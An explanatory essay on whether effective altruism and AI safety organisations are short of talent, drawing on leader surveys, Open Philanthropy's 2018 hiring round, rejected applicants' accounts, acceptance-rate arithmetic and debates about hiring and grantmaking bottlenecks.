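In the recap, its fullest statement about these figures, 80,000 Hours backed away from them substantially. It still concluded that leaders thought their recent hires added a great deal, plausibly more than a six-figure annual donation to the same organisation would. But it thought mistakes had probably inflated the numbers, and it advised job seekers, employers and funders not to rely on them.

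80,000 Hours believed that most of the leaders had spent only a couple of minutes on their answers. Leaders might have overvalued their recent hires because they were flattering themselves about their own hiring or failing to imagine how they would adjust if someone left. Their answers could also have been too low if they were embarrassed to name a very large sum, feared putting off donors by suggesting that donations achieved little, or forgot that a junior employee could become a manager and make it possible to hire others.

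According to the recap, the figures were most useful to people these organisations had recently hired, who should probably not quit to earn money and donate it to their old employer. For someone choosing between working for an organisation and donating to it, a very high figure was mainly a reason to consider donating to one with less money. 80,000 Hours also noted that these organisations together had only about 20 to 40 openings a year and accepted fewer than one in ten applications.

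80,000 Hours then proposed a new draft question. A leader is about to make his next hire when a genie appears and offers him a choice. The genie can create a new applicant, who is better than the next best applicant by the same percentage as the last hire seemed to be when the leader was assessing her. Or the genie can give a sum of money to any organisations or people the leader names. How large would the sum have to be for him not to mind which he got?

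This version fixes several problems with the old question. The leader gains something either way, so he doesn't have to put a price on a loss. He judges the applicant by what he could see before hiring her. He can also send the money wherever it will do the most good, so an institute with plenty of money no longer has a reason to name an enormous sum. But he has to remember how much better one person seemed than another months ago, which the old question was meant to avoid. He also has to estimate the good the new hire will do over the rest of her life, including in other jobs.

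In the forum discussion of *Why do some organisations say their recent hires are worth so much?*, one commenter urged 80,000 Hours to drop the old question and strongly advised against "any question involving genies". The commenter thought people had trouble interpreting such questions because the questions don't match any decision people actually face, and couldn't see who would act differently after reading the answers. The commenter suggested that a simple scale might work better, running from an employee who helps the organisation do its current work "a tiny bit better" to one who makes important new work possible.

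Another commenter noticed a problem with the phrase "for you or anyone" in the 2018 question. Being unable to work for anybody for three years may damage a researcher's whole career, so a leader who took this into account would be valuing much more than three years of work.

### How 80,000 Hours used such values to judge itself

80,000 Hours used similar valuations to work out whether its advice was worth the cost. In its *Annual review December 2017*, it tried to measure both its costs and its results in "donor dollars", meaning how much donors would have been willing to pay for them. It counted the people who had changed their career plans because of its advice and rated each change 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 by how much good it expected the change to do. In the forum discussion *80,000 Hours annual review released*, a staff member valued the average change rated 1 at $7,000 and a change rated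 100 at more than $1 million.

In its *Annual Review – December 2018*, 80,000 Hours explained where the larger figure came from. It had asked donors and researchers in the movement how much they valued someone entering one of these more senior positions several years sooner, and they typically said $1 million to $3 million in donations. It recorded ten new changes of this kind that year, as many as in all previous years combined. It also said it knew of many criticisms of the method, including significant reasons it could overstate the results.

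80,000 Hours estimated that it had spent about $45,000 and 0.45 years of staff time for every change rated 100, or the equivalent in smaller changes. If each was worth $1 million to $3 million, the benefits were roughly 20 to 70 times the money spent. 80,000 Hours, which also ran the surveys, therefore had an interest in high valuations of staff.

But high valuations also make 80,000 Hours' own staff time more expensive. At the 2018 median for a senior hire, $1 million a year, 0.45 years of staff time costs $450,000, and the benefits fall to between two and six times the total cost. 80,000 Hours preferred a comparison without dollar values. It thought the typical change rated 100 gave an important problem at least one more year of work about as useful as that of its own staff. Each such change had taken 0.45 years of staff time, so the work gained was still more than double the time spent.

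### The 2024 survey

Rethink Priorities surveyed 25 people at the Meta Coordination Forum in 2024, asking about future hires and separating several things that the earlier surveys had combined. The organisers had chosen attendees with a particular focus on the movement's funding and public image, so the answers provide little evidence about AI safety employers and are more useful as a test of the question.

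Rethink Priorities asked leaders to imagine a typical hiring round and say how much money would compensate them for having to hire their second choice, and how much for not filling the job at all. It also asked how much money the whole movement would need to receive in place of a new member with the same lifetime potential as a typical hire.

| Average answer | Junior | Senior |
|---|---|---|
| First choice instead of second choice | $88,737 | $455,278 |
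| First choice instead of an empty job | $272,222 | $1,450,000 |
| A comparable person joining the movement for life | $2,037,500 | $7,308,333 |

The gap between the first and second choices is less than a tenth of the average 2018 valuation for both junior and senior hires. Rethink Priorities explained that the older figures were for losing an existing employee for three years, assuming she would not be replaced and could not work elsewhere. The new questions, about a hiring round, did not specify a length of time. If leaders were thinking of a single year, leaving the job empty for three years would cost about $820,000 for a junior hire and $4.4 million for a senior one, which is not so far below the 2018 averages of $1.05 million and $7.4 million.

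Leaders' answers to most of these questions still differed by a factor of 100 to 1,000, and some leaders told Rethink Priorities that the questions were hard to understand. As in the earlier surveys, the averages tend to be well above the typical answer.

Rethink Priorities suggested that a project that brought in one additional person a year as good as a typical junior employee would seem to justify a budget of $2 million. This follows only if the person would not have joined otherwise and goes on to do as much as someone an employer has chosen. The respondents expected most of a hire's value to come from outside the job she was applying for. Someone who joins the movement but can't find useful work in it won't produce that value.

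On average, leaders valued their second choice about two-thirds as much as their first. That fraction may be too low, because hiring tests are imprecise. An employer who repeated the round with different exercises might well put someone else first, so the real difference between the top two candidates is probably smaller than it seems to the employer.

Even so, most of these employers would have gained a lot by hiring their second choice if the first had turned them down. It is less clear whether they would also gain by hiring both. Rethink Priorities found that the median value of a second-choice junior candidate was $95,000, which it thought might be about what the hire would cost.

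## Hiring rounds and applicants' accounts

In the surveys, leaders answered questions about people they had already chosen. Hiring rounds provide more information about the other applicants, and Open Philanthropy published an unusually frank account of one it ran in 2018.

### Five research analysts at Open Philanthropy

In February 2018 Open Philanthropy advertised for "generalist" research analysts, and by December it had hired five. In *Reflections on Our 2018 Generalist Research Analyst Recruiting*, Muehlhauser (2019) explained how he had managed the round. Some of the analysts would evaluate past grants, and others would examine the assumptions behind Open Philanthropy's choice of causes. AI was one of those causes, but the jobs weren't for AI safety researchers.

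Muehlhauser promoted the jobs on the 80,000 Hours podcast and on social media, emailed university departments and mailing lists, and wrote to promising people himself. Applicants sent in a résumé, did three work tests at home and had an interview. The best of them came to the office for a three-month trial. Open Philanthropy paid applicants for the work tests. It gave those on trial a salary and health insurance, plus three months' severance pay if it didn't hire them. Fewer than 1% of applicants withdrew.

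Muehlhauser didn't give the total number of applicants, but one applicant later wrote that there were many hundreds. More than a hundred had very strong résumés and seemed to share Open Philanthropy's aims. Open Philanthropy invited seventeen people to the trial, and twelve took part. It hired four of the twelve, plus one person who was excused from the trial because their work tests were so good. At least 95 applicants with very strong résumés were therefore not hired.

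He mainly concluded that the pool of applicants was "quite strong" but that Open Philanthropy was bad at judging them and putting them to work. In most cases he and his colleagues couldn't tell who suited the job until about two months into the trial. With twelve people in the trial, that came to two years of paid work before they could choose. He doubted that they could reduce the time to much less than four to six weeks per person.

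It took so long partly because Open Philanthropy had never done much of this work, so it had no finished examples to show people and little training material. Some of the work tests came from GiveWell, which had refined them over several years. These were fair and reliable but not very similar to the job. A new test was closer to the job but may have favoured people who already knew certain ideas. Muehlhauser thought it could take years to produce good training materials. He suspected that several of the people he had turned away could excel at Open Philanthropy in future, and he offered to put some of the strongest in touch with other employers.

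He also recorded where the best candidates had come from.

| | Number | Heard of the job through several sources in existing networks | Might not have applied without encouragement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did best on the work tests | 58 | 90% | 26% |
| Invited to the trial | 17 | at least 10 | 7 |
| Hired | 5 | at least 2 | 3 |

The last column counts people who he thought had at least a 25% chance of not applying without Open Philanthropy's encouragement. These figures give some support to the leaders who said that talent was scarce. Even with a hundred promising applicants, Open Philanthropy might have missed three of the five people it most wanted if it hadn't encouraged them to apply. None of the 58 came from approaches to strangers. About 30% of them would have needed a visa to work in the United States, which was fairly difficult to get in 2018, regardless of ability.

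Open Philanthropy did not respond by hiring more people from the same pool. Karnofsky wrote in *Our Progress in 2018 and Plans for 2019* that another hiring round was already under way, but that Open Philanthropy had not advertised it publicly and would probably give far fewer people a trial.

### Twenty applications and no offer

An applicant whom Open Philanthropy turned down in 2018 wrote about it under a pseudonym on the EA Forum the following February. According to *After one year of applying for EA jobs*, the applicant had sought 20 positions in twelve months and received no offers. The applicant had ranked 16th out of about 6,000 German medical students and had published eight peer-reviewed papers while studying.

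The post lists the hours the applicant spent on each application, which add up to about 300, or seven to eight weeks of full-time work. The applicant thought the total would roughly double if it included the time spent finding vacancies, choosing between them and looking into visas. The applicant was paid in four of the 20 application processes.

The applicant reached the final stage for five jobs that went to somebody else: chief of staff to the philosopher Will MacAskill, researcher at Effective Giving UK, head of research operations at the Global Priorities Institute in Oxford, and two project management jobs at the Future of Humanity Institute. Two more employers offered a final test or trial, which the applicant declined. The applicant gave up on another job because of visa problems, one employer decided to hire nobody, and one never replied. Nine applications failed earlier, including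 one to the Future of Humanity Institute's Research Scholars Programme that took 50 hours. Open Philanthropy also turned down a biosecurity grant application that had taken 40 hours.

Employers usually gave feedback after a final stage, mostly telling applicants that they were good enough to hire but that someone else was better. Employers may say this to be kind. If they meant it, though, they had at least two suitable people for one vacancy, which is a shortage of jobs rather than of talent.

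The applicant had expected the job search to be easy, after going to several conferences, talking to dozens of people and reading most of 80,000 Hours' advice. People inside the movement seem to have misjudged the odds too. The applicant estimated that about half of the employers said they were surprised by how strong the candidates were. More than one person had encouraged the applicant to apply for chief operating officer of Open Philanthropy, a job that went to someone who had held the same role in Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign. Good advice may also have increased competition by directing people to the same jobs. When the applicant asked ten well-informed people to rank the available options, six put the research analyst job at Open Philanthropy first.

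Personal invitations to apply also raised false hopes. The applicant had taken them to mean "half-way there", and a friend had described one as almost a job offer. Muehlhauser replied that nearly all of Open Philanthropy's invitations were only lightly personalised, but that ending them would hurt recruitment, since such encouragement may have brought in three of his five hires.

He also warned against treating a rejection as a verdict on someone's ability. He thought Open Philanthropy probably turned away many people who would have done well, either immediately or after three months' training. Candidates who scored very well on the third work test had a decent chance of suiting the job, but he and his colleagues often had "no clue" about those with middling or low scores.

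None of the 20 positions was a technical AI safety research post. The closest were project manager for AI governance research and chief operating officer of Ought, a small AI research organisation. The applicant had considered taking a master's degree in machine learning to do safety research, but had not done so. The account is good evidence that a very able generalist could fail to find work at these organisations. It is almost no evidence about Todd's 2015 example, because he was writing about people who could do AI safety research, and their applications might have turned out very differently.

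### What others reported

Other people replied with their own figures. One had won a place on the same Research Scholars Programme after spending at least 101 hours on applications in 2018. Open Philanthropy had rejected this person at the same work test as the original applicant. OpenAI had taken more than six months to reject their fellowship application, and they had studied machine learning for 175 hours beforehand. This application is the closest any of these accounts comes to technical AI research. The scholar said they could afford the search only because they had more than $10,000 in savings and could move back in with their parents.

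Another person applied for about ten roles over five months and received two offers. One was from the Centre for Effective Altruism, which had given trials to about as many people as it had openings. The other was from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, for a communications and assistant's job that seemed to have very few candidates, even in 2018.

A recent graduate of one of the world's top universities had made more than 20 unsuccessful applications in seven months, and said this had worsened their depression and anxiety. These accounts can't show how often applicants succeeded, because people with painful stories had more reason to write. The original applicant agreed that 20 applications was unusual, but knew several people with strong academic records who had applied for at least five jobs and got none.

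Charity Science, which worked on global health, estimated that it rejected half of its applicants after reading their résumés and eventually hired 2.5% of all applicants. According to figures agent18 collected, 66 people applied within two weeks for two jobs at the Effective Altruism Foundation in November 2018. The foundation interviewed ten, gave trials to four and hired two, or 3%.

### How many jobs there were

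In October 2018, 80,000 Hours estimated that the organisations in its survey had hired roughly 30 to 50 people over the previous year. Its May 2019 recap gave a figure of 20 to 40 openings a year, which 80,000 Hours pointed out was fewer than a single large consulting firm would have. It also warned that the acceptance rate was sometimes "well under" 10%. Both estimates are rough, so the lower 2019 figure doesn't necessarily mean that hiring had slowed.

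A rate of 10% makes repeated failure sound much less likely than it was. If each application has the same chance of success and the results are independent, the chance of getting no offers from *n* applications is

$$(1-p)^n$$

where *p* is the chance of success each time. With 20 applications this comes to 12% if *p* is 10%, 36% if it is 5%, and 60% if it is 2.5%, the rate at Charity Science. At that last rate, most people who applied 20 times would fail every time. Real applications aren't independent, because the same weakness can put off several employers, and a candidate who keeps reaching the final stage should do better than average. Even so, the applicant did not need extraordinarily bad luck to end the year without a job.

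### Why a rejection rate says so little

A low acceptance rate can have several explanations. Suppose an institute receives 100 applications and hires one person. She may have been the only applicant who could do the work. Or perhaps 30 of them could have done it, but the institute had only one vacancy. Or perhaps 95 applied only because they had heard that the institute was desperate for staff. The institute rejects 99% of applicants in all three cases. The low success rate of Open Philanthropy's AI fellowship is ambiguous for the same reason.

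agent18 argued in 2020 that Open Philanthropy and the Effective Altruism Foundation were not talent constrained, because they had advertised for people and found them. A friend's criticism, which agent18 published with the essay, was that it mixed up two kinds of evidence, leaders' statements that they were short of talent and records of how many applicants they turned away. The friend also raised much the same objection about pay as Naik had: nobody says that there are no onions, only that there are none at ten rupees a kilo.

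Acceptance rates also depend on how many jobs each person applies for. When the Centre for Effective Altruism published data on its own recruitment in 2022, a commenter responded with an example in which 50 people in the movement have a certain skill and all of them apply for the five jobs that require it. Each employer accepts 2% of its applicants, and 45 people end up without a job. If there were 50 such jobs and everyone applied for all of them, each employer would still accept 2%, but everyone would find work.

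Other data could distinguish between the explanations. If the necessary skill is rare, employers should leave jobs empty or advertise them again, and should say that the runners-up could not have done the work. If there are too few jobs, employers should fill them easily and regret losing the runners-up. If applicants misjudge their odds, they should give estimates that are far too high when asked beforehand, and fewer should apply once employers publish the numbers. More than one of these explanations can be true of the same job.

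The time it takes to fill a job is harder to interpret. Open Philanthropy took ten months in 2018, despite having a hundred strong résumés, because it tested applicants slowly. Another employer said it spent eight months and hundreds of hours on one hiring process, then made offers to two people who had stood out very early.

It would be more informative to ask employers whether they would hire the runner-up if a donor paid the salary. An employer who says yes is short of money. One who says no because the runner-up couldn't do the job is short of talent, and one who says no because nobody has time to train or manage another person has an entry bottleneck. Few employers have volunteered such information. agent18 quotes one of them, Wildeford, as saying he had no problem finding junior staff for the charities he helped to run. He was also turning down strong senior applicants whom he "would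 otherwise really love to hire".

### From 2021 to 2026

The 2022 data cover 12 of the Centre for Effective Altruism's vacancies between January 2021 and April 2022, when the organisation was growing fast. Most of the jobs involved work such as running events and supporting local groups, and none was in AI safety research. Each attracted about 54 applications. Seven of the 12 were ordinary hiring rounds, and the other five were open invitations to express interest that led to no direct hires.

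The Centre first calculated that it had hired 2.4% of applicants in the ordinary rounds, but this left out one round in which it hired nobody. A commenter calculated a rate of 1.85%, based on seven hires from about 378 applications, and a staff member agreed that this figure was more useful. Including the five invitations makes the rate 1.1%.

To see whether this was unusual, the Centre compared its search for a product manager with data on technology companies from Ashby, a recruiting platform. The Centre had 52 applicants, interviewed 28 in a first screening, gave two a work trial and hired one. The companies hired about 4% of applicants, twice the Centre's rate. The Centre didn't consider this a large difference, but the commenter did. The companies made offers to 8 or 9% of their applicants, and about half of the people who received one declined. Everyone who received an offer in the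 Centre's ordinary rounds accepted it. The commenter took this as a sign that even the best candidates had few other offers in the movement. The staff member thought they accepted because the Centre's applicants were more committed to its work.

The same staff member said none of the finalists had ever been a product manager. People who seemed to suit the job often declined to apply. The Centre could therefore reject 98% of applicants and still be short of experienced ones. When it advertised for another product manager a few months later, the vacancy appeared on job boards outside the movement and drew 113 applicants. The staff member said the standard had hardly changed, and the person hired in the first round would have been a top candidate in the second. If the Centre again hired one person, its acceptance rate would have halved only because more people saw the advertisement.

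By 2025 some jobs were attracting far more applicants. Ball (2025), in *Is EA still ‘talent-constrained’?*, described applying for about 25 jobs since January, each with hundreds of applicants, including one at Open Philanthropy with more than 1,200. A staff member at 80,000 Hours replied that the five hiring rounds she had run there had each drawn between 91 and 137 applicants.

Hundreds of applicants for a job were common by then. *Congestion and signaling in the job market* (2025) cites a Business Insider article by Aki Ito, for which the hiring software company Greenhouse found that an average vacancy received 242 applications, nearly three times as many as in 2017. The rounds at 80,000 Hours drew about half as many. A commenter on Ball's post was sure that most of the 1,200 applications to Open Philanthropy were worthless, because people now use software to apply for jobs in bulk.

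The complaint came up again in February 2026, when *80,000 Hours says we need more people* asked why candidates with elite credentials still couldn't find jobs if the problems were so urgent. The manager of the 80,000 Hours job board answered that such candidates often lacked the skills and background knowledge required, and that employers could not manage many more people. Neither gave figures on vacancies or runners-up.

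In the discussion of Ball's post, a woman whose organisation advertises jobs in animal advocacy said it had listed about 3,000 between 2021 and 2024. Employers had to readvertise 18% of the roughly 380 "high impact" jobs, compared with 2.5% of the others. This would be expected if suitable people are rare. But her definition of a high-impact job partly depended on whether it needed a scarce skill, which may explain some of the difference.

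Another commenter, who hired researchers, knew of dozens or even hundreds of people he would be keen to employ in that role. He had much more trouble finding someone who could work out a research strategy and carry it through without supervision.

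## What critics said was scarce, and how 80,000 Hours revised the claim

By October 2018, readers of the EA Forum were asking how employers could be short of talent and still turn away people who seemed well qualified. 80,000 Hours answered in the same post that discussed the dollar values leaders had put on recent hires. Most critics accepted the explanation but thought it described a shortage of something other than talent, and they spent the next six months arguing about what was scarce.

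### Why employers hired slowly

The usual advice to new projects is to hire slowly, and 80,000 Hours had followed it since hearing it at Y Combinator, a Californian programme for start-ups. When a team grows quickly, colleagues find it harder to coordinate, and newcomers may not understand what the organisation is trying to do. The number of possible conflicts also rises. 80,000 Hours described this growth as factorial, which is an exaggeration if only pairs count, but pairs still multiply faster than staff. Ten people form 45 pairs, and twenty form 190.

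An employer who limits growth for these reasons, like one with too few managers, has a fixed number of "hiring slots" each year. They would be delighted if someone outstanding applied, but once they have enough good applicants to fill the slots, one more makes almost no difference.

According to 80,000 Hours, the surveyed organisations all had fewer than 30 staff, so one disgruntled recruit could demoralise the team and temporarily undo the work of several good hires. Even at well-run projects, a substantial share of recruits leave before their work has made up for the time managers spent finding and supervising them.

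Trust also takes time to build. Many projects train and watch newcomers for a while before giving them high-stakes work, because even good performers can make serious mistakes through inexperience. Some of the organisations also had unconventional moral views or unusual standards of reasoning, so they couldn't rely on common sense to keep newcomers in agreement with the rest of the team. They looked for people who already shared their outlook and rejected others who seemed suitable on paper. Some applicants could have done the job but couldn't yet prove it.

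80,000 Hours concluded that hiring could hold back even an organisation that kept a high bar and did not plan to hire many people. It suggested that readers consider larger employers, such as government agencies and established foundations, which could train many recruits at once. It offered all this as a possible explanation, without figures on how often each problem arose. In Open Philanthropy's trials, a well-documented case of trust taking time to build, managers needed about two months to judge most candidates.

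Wildeford, who helped run several charities, replied that the explanation was helpful but that the real problem was the message sent by leaders' enormous valuations and general talk of talent gaps. Wildeford thought it could lead people to aim for these jobs in particular, when doing so was worth less than it appeared.

Another commenter objected to the wording. An organisation that is "funding constrained" can use more money now, but on 80,000 Hours' account, a "talent constrained" organisation often couldn't use the talent already available to it. Readers naturally assume that such similar phrases describe the same kind of constraint. The commenter proposed "hiring bottleneck" or "organizational capacity bottleneck" instead, because employers were constrained "by their capacity to deploy additional talent".

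This objection is correct about ordinary applicants, even by the test Todd set in 2015, because one more competent worker adds very little to an employer with no slots left. But some workers use up less of an employer's capacity than others. In the discussion of 80,000 Hours' *Survey of EA org leaders about what skills and experience* (2018), Wildeford wrote that he felt limited much more by money, management capacity and worries about growing too quickly than by a lack of applicants. Someone replied that part of being a talented applicant is not straining these things. A volunteer who already knows the projects and has earned the managers' trust can start work at once, and a good manager makes room for others. The disagreement was therefore partly about whether to count such people as talent. If employers meant such people, the shortage was real, but few recent graduates could have filled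 it.

Wildeford wondered whether he was less picky than other employers, or wrong about how good his applicants were. A commenter suggested that organisations concerned with the far future had fewer committed people to choose from, and that AI researchers could earn hundreds of thousands of dollars at OpenAI or Google. Wildeford said he also selected for commitment to effective altruism. He thought the movement's most involved members might be harder to attract to his organisations, since they tended to care most about the far future. Two weeks later he reported that Rethink Priorities was "completely overwhelmed with high-quality applicants" and was growing as fast as it responsibly could.

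### Senior and junior jobs

A commenter, apparently Gregory Lewis, suggested how both sides could be right. He divided jobs at organisations concerned with the long-term future into two rough classes.

Employers wanted to hire everyone who met their standard for senior jobs, but that standard was very high. A candidate might have to be ready to run a research group or manage all of an organisation's operations. People at this level need little supervision, and many supervise others. A bright person a few years out of university would find these skills hard to acquire and even harder to demonstrate.

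For junior jobs, the requirements were broader, and employers expected to train and closely manage the people they hired. Lewis thought an excellent candidate might be worth three times as much as a very good one, so employers could still badly want better applicants. But there would be too few places for all the good ones. A senior researcher couldn't manage dozens of juniors at a time even if she did nothing else, and she might reasonably prefer to do some research.

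Lewis called this a hunch, but it explains much of the evidence from surveys and hiring rounds. A director looking for someone to lead a research team and a graduate with twenty rejections could both be describing the market accurately. He also pointed out that good generalist researchers might be as rare as good technical AI safety researchers, but that more people could easily rule themselves out of the technical job. A large number of applicants for generalist jobs is therefore weak evidence of a surplus of technical safety researchers.

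The shortage of senior leaders has outlasted the original argument. *Why it's so hard to get experienced senior managers for EA* quotes a later statement by 80,000 Hours that a lack of senior management, strategy and operations leaders seriously limits the growth of AI safety organisations. The post contrasts this with a shortage of funding and calls the situation "extremely stupid". Experienced managers exist, but employers often want only those who are also experienced members of the effective altruism movement.

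#### The harm to people who didn't get in

Lewis worried about the harm to readers who confused the two classes. He imagined Alice, a 23-year-old management consultant, who hears that jobs in the movement do more good than consultancy and that employers want able people. She leaves a promising career, spends a long and unsuccessful period as an "EA perennial applicant", and ends up worse off. He wanted employers to describe exactly the kind of people they would hire however many applied, and to publish the number of applicants for each junior position. He thought people who didn't fit those descriptions should apply without quitting their jobs.

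Denise Melchin had given a similar warning in the survey discussion. She wrote that applications had risen sharply in number and quality, and that people who had taken the talk of talent constraints seriously were finding they had poor prospects "even if they are very talented and competent". The movement was growing faster than the number of jobs. She saw plenty of useful work elsewhere, but thought the movement didn't know enough to direct people to it.

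Todd still thought it would be very useful for more people to consider applying, provided they had a good back-up plan. Melchin asked him how much better the successful candidate would be if the number of applicants doubled, and whether that would make up for the other applicants' wasted effort. She also feared that frustrated applicants would drift away, leaving employers with fewer people to choose from in later years.

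Nobody in the discussion worked out an answer, but a rough estimate is possible. If ability follows a bell curve and the employer always picks the best person, doubling the pool from 50 to 100 raises the ability of the person hired by about a quarter of a standard deviation on average. The 50 additional applicants would spend a total of 750 hours if each application took 15 hours, the average in *After one year of applying for EA jobs*. Most would spend less, because employers reject many people early. The improvement could easily be worth this much time for a research director, but probably not for an assistant whose employer can barely tell the top ten applicants apart.

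80,000 Hours agreed that there was a trade-off and was unsure how strongly to encourage people to apply. It knew of people who had assumed a job was too competitive for them, but who were found later and did very well in it. Many others who got jobs said they had almost not applied. Another commenter had learned a lot from writing research proposals and other tests, and found most rejections useful. Melchin replied that the strongest candidates gave up the most for such lessons, because they went furthest in each process and had the best alternatives.

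Two commenters thought social pressure discouraged the obvious remedy, working somewhere else. One feared that people who had absorbed the message about talent would see a government job as failure and gradually lose interest in the movement's aims. Another blamed a habit of valuing "EA-approved work", which was especially risky to pursue because what counted as approved kept changing.

These surplus candidates led a commenter known as AGB to lower his estimate of the value of one more applicant. He had assumed that the runner-up for a job would find almost equally valuable work elsewhere. He now thought the runner-up would probably spend a long time unemployed, or keep an ordinary job and donate a modest sum. AGB based this on private information about who was failing to get junior jobs. Readers couldn't check that information, though Wildeford said his own recent hiring confirmed it.

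### Too few people to judge new projects

If existing employers could grow only slowly, new ones might hire the people they turned away. Alfrink (2019), in *EA is vetting-constrained*, posted on March 9, argued that the money and people for new employers were already available. The movement had billions of dollars and many capable people who couldn't find work in it. Alfrink estimated that at least 10 to 20 young organisations wanted to use the money to employ these people, and he knew five of the founders personally.

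He saw this as a problem of delegation, in which a funder needs some way to tell whether the person given a task can do it. Companies use performance reviews and academics rely on prestige, while effective altruism relied on a few professional grantmakers. He suspected that these grantmakers passed over the new organisations partly because they thought them too weak, and partly because they didn't have time to check and played safe by funding established ones.

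His evidence was two stories about start-ups. One got an interview with a funder, then learned that the funder lacked the expertise to evaluate its work and relied heavily on references. The other approached at least four funders. Three deferred to the fourth, which promised an answer in November, then December, then after the holidays, and still hadn't given one. That funder had told the start-up it lacked the capacity to review the application properly. Alfrink first posted anonymously because he feared that criticising potential funders might endanger projects he was associated with.

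He also said that EA Funds, which pools donations and lets grantmakers allocate them, mostly supported safe choices. A commenter noticed that he was citing a round from August 2018, and the two rounds since then had included less established projects.

#### What grantmakers replied

Melchin managed the EA Meta Fund, the part of EA Funds that paid for projects to build up the movement, and she had just run its first open application round. The fund received far fewer applications than she had expected, and she could have spent more time on each. It supported roughly a quarter of them. She was reasonably confident that about half fell below the bar for funding. The remaining quarter seemed borderline, and looking into them further usually confirmed her first impression. A year later the fund was still getting only about 12 applications a round.

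These are the best figures anyone produced in the argument, and they count against Alfrink's diagnosis for this fund. If grantmakers' time had been the limit, Melchin would have had more applications than she could assess. But she had spare time, and thought the fund needed to seek out and mentor people who might start good projects. Her percentages were rough, though, and she said other areas might differ. Founders may also not apply to a fund they expect to turn them down.

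Claire Zabel, who had made grants in this area at Open Philanthropy, thought Alfrink was partly right. Open Philanthropy had already taken some of the easiest opportunities, and each further grant took more work. A typical applicant might have a vague idea, no team yet, and a case that was hard to understand. A grantmaker then had to judge the applicant and also advise her or persuade her to change direction. Zabel therefore wanted the movement to produce more experienced grantmakers and mentors. She suspected that lowering the standard for grants would be bad for the world, but couldn't easily explain why.

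In another reply, the researcher Jan Kulveit argued that the shortage was of experts whose judgement grantmakers could rely on. A grantmaker assessing an ambitious AI alignment project often has to consult an expert, and junior experts hesitate to endorse anything complicated. The few people whose judgement would settle the matter are busy with other work, so he thought hiring more grantmakers would help less than Alfrink hoped. A commenter who worked with individual funders disagreed. He wrote that venture capitalists are rarely leading experts in the fields they invest in and rely heavily on the strength of the founders. He thought most of the projects he saw needed no deep technical knowledge to assess.

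Another commenter pointed out that the amount of vetting a funder needs also depends on its standards. A funder willing to support anyone needs none, while one with impossibly high standards can never do enough. He thought standards were too high, because worrying about the movement's reputation made it harder to try new things. He also wanted funders to defer to each other less, and compared the situation to a Silicon Valley with only one venture capital fund. Nobody in the discussion reported testing his view, which a funder could have done by making small grants to randomly chosen borderline applicants and following up a year later.

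One suggested new purpose for earning to give was to fund new organisations through donor lotteries. If a hundred people each put $10,000 into one of ten lotteries, the ten winners would each have $100,000 to give away, enough to fund a new organisation for its first year. The winners would also learn how to judge projects.

Alfrink returned to the subject in 2021, when he thought the problem had become more pressing. The Meta Fund had rejected a project of his without giving any reason, which left him guessing what it wanted. By contrast, when he ran RAISE, an earlier AI safety education project, one funder had talked to him for about an hour every month and eventually withdrew, which gave him the information he needed to stop. He proposed that funders be generous with a first short grant, talk to the recipient regularly, and end the funding as soon as they lost confidence. Funders could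 then observe recipients after a grant instead of doing some of the judging beforehand.

Others later applied Kulveit's diagnosis directly to AI safety. After Open Philanthropy had become Coefficient Giving, a commenter on *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* couldn't understand how the funder could be begging for grantmakers while a second fund existed and organisations still lacked money. A grantmaker there replied that senior and specialist posts needed years of experience, but generalist posts often suited people straight out of university. If so, at least some of the shortage was easier to fix than Kulveit had thought.

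### Missing structure and missing acquaintances

Kulveit (2019) had published his own diagnosis, *What to do with people?*, three days before Alfrink's. It started from Nick Beckstead's remark that the movement had no good use for large numbers of people. Teach for America, which trains graduates to work in poor American schools, can give thousands of people the same clear task. Beckstead saw nothing similar for the movement's most important aims, and didn't think it needed 2,000 people working on AI strategy.

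According to Kulveit, effective altruists were too good at setting priorities. Each looked for the single best job, and because they had similar educations and friends, they reached similar conclusions. Several hundred analytical graduates with little practical experience might all apply to be research analysts at Open Philanthropy, while employers elsewhere struggled to fill more specialised jobs. He suspected that, for some jobs, the time all the applicants spent competing added up to years of work.

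He wanted people to divide large problems into smaller ones and find someone to take responsibility for each. For example, the Center for the Governance of AI in Oxford had a long research agenda. He thought its own researchers should take the most important questions, but could give others to outside affiliates or to participants in AI Safety Camp, where newcomers try out research. He also thought 80,000 Hours could teach its coaching methods to the dozens of people employed to run local groups, instead of advising a small fraction of its readers.

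Wildeford replied that earning to give could absorb an almost unlimited number of people. Kulveit asked him how much more useful work would result if Open Philanthropy had another $1 billion. Kulveit also noted that a philosophy postdoc in Prague might earn as little as £1,100 a month, so earning to give was a poor option for many people outside rich countries.

A commenter called Moses thought the theory of hierarchies was unnecessary. Moses argued that a hundred people needed managing for every one willing to manage, so people should stop looking for a manager and start something themselves. Kulveit answered that without some structure, people would find it harder to see what to start. Another commenter doubted that most people could manage themselves, let alone run an organisation.

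The most practical objection was that volunteers are unreliable. GiveWell had had trouble with them, and another group had replaced them with paid staff. Kulveit, who had helped build the Czech Wikipedia, cited the encyclopedia as proof that volunteers can run a large hierarchy. He thought the important thing was for somebody to spend enough time coordinating. He expected six volunteers who each work a tenth of the week, plus a coordinator who works two-fifths of it, to achieve much more than ten such volunteers alone, though both groups put in the same total time. Wikipedia shows that a volunteer hierarchy can produce encyclopedia articles, but those are easy to divide up and correct, and research on AI alignment may not be.

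In *Dealing with Network Constraints (My Model of EA Careers)*, published in February, Arnold (2019) argued that personal networks were scarce. Ray Arnold worked on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI. He wrote that young projects lack the money and time for long hiring rounds, so people start working with people they know. These projects need websites, accounts and board members, and a moderately competent person can often help, but she may have trouble hearing about them and getting to know the founders.

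His main evidence was his own job. He joined LessWrong when it had two people, both of whom already knew him and his abilities well. It had since grown to five, hiring about one person a year. He first said that the "median EA" could find work this way, but when a commenter asked him to be more precise, he put LessWrong's staff between the 60th and 90th percentiles. He guessed that 5 to 30 existing organisations hired between 5 and 100 people a year in total. The commenter replied that even 100 jobs couldn't support thousands of people.

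Arnold describes how small organisations avoid having to vet strangers, but it doesn't follow that more networking would create more jobs. If LessWrong can take one person a year, an applicant who befriends its staff may simply get the place instead of someone else. The number of jobs rises only if acquaintances start projects that wouldn't otherwise exist, or if founders who trust a newcomer can hire sooner. Arnold expected some of this, because each new project gives later arrivals another place to join. He advised people to donate a little and save enough to spend some time on badly paid work, which rules out those who can't save.

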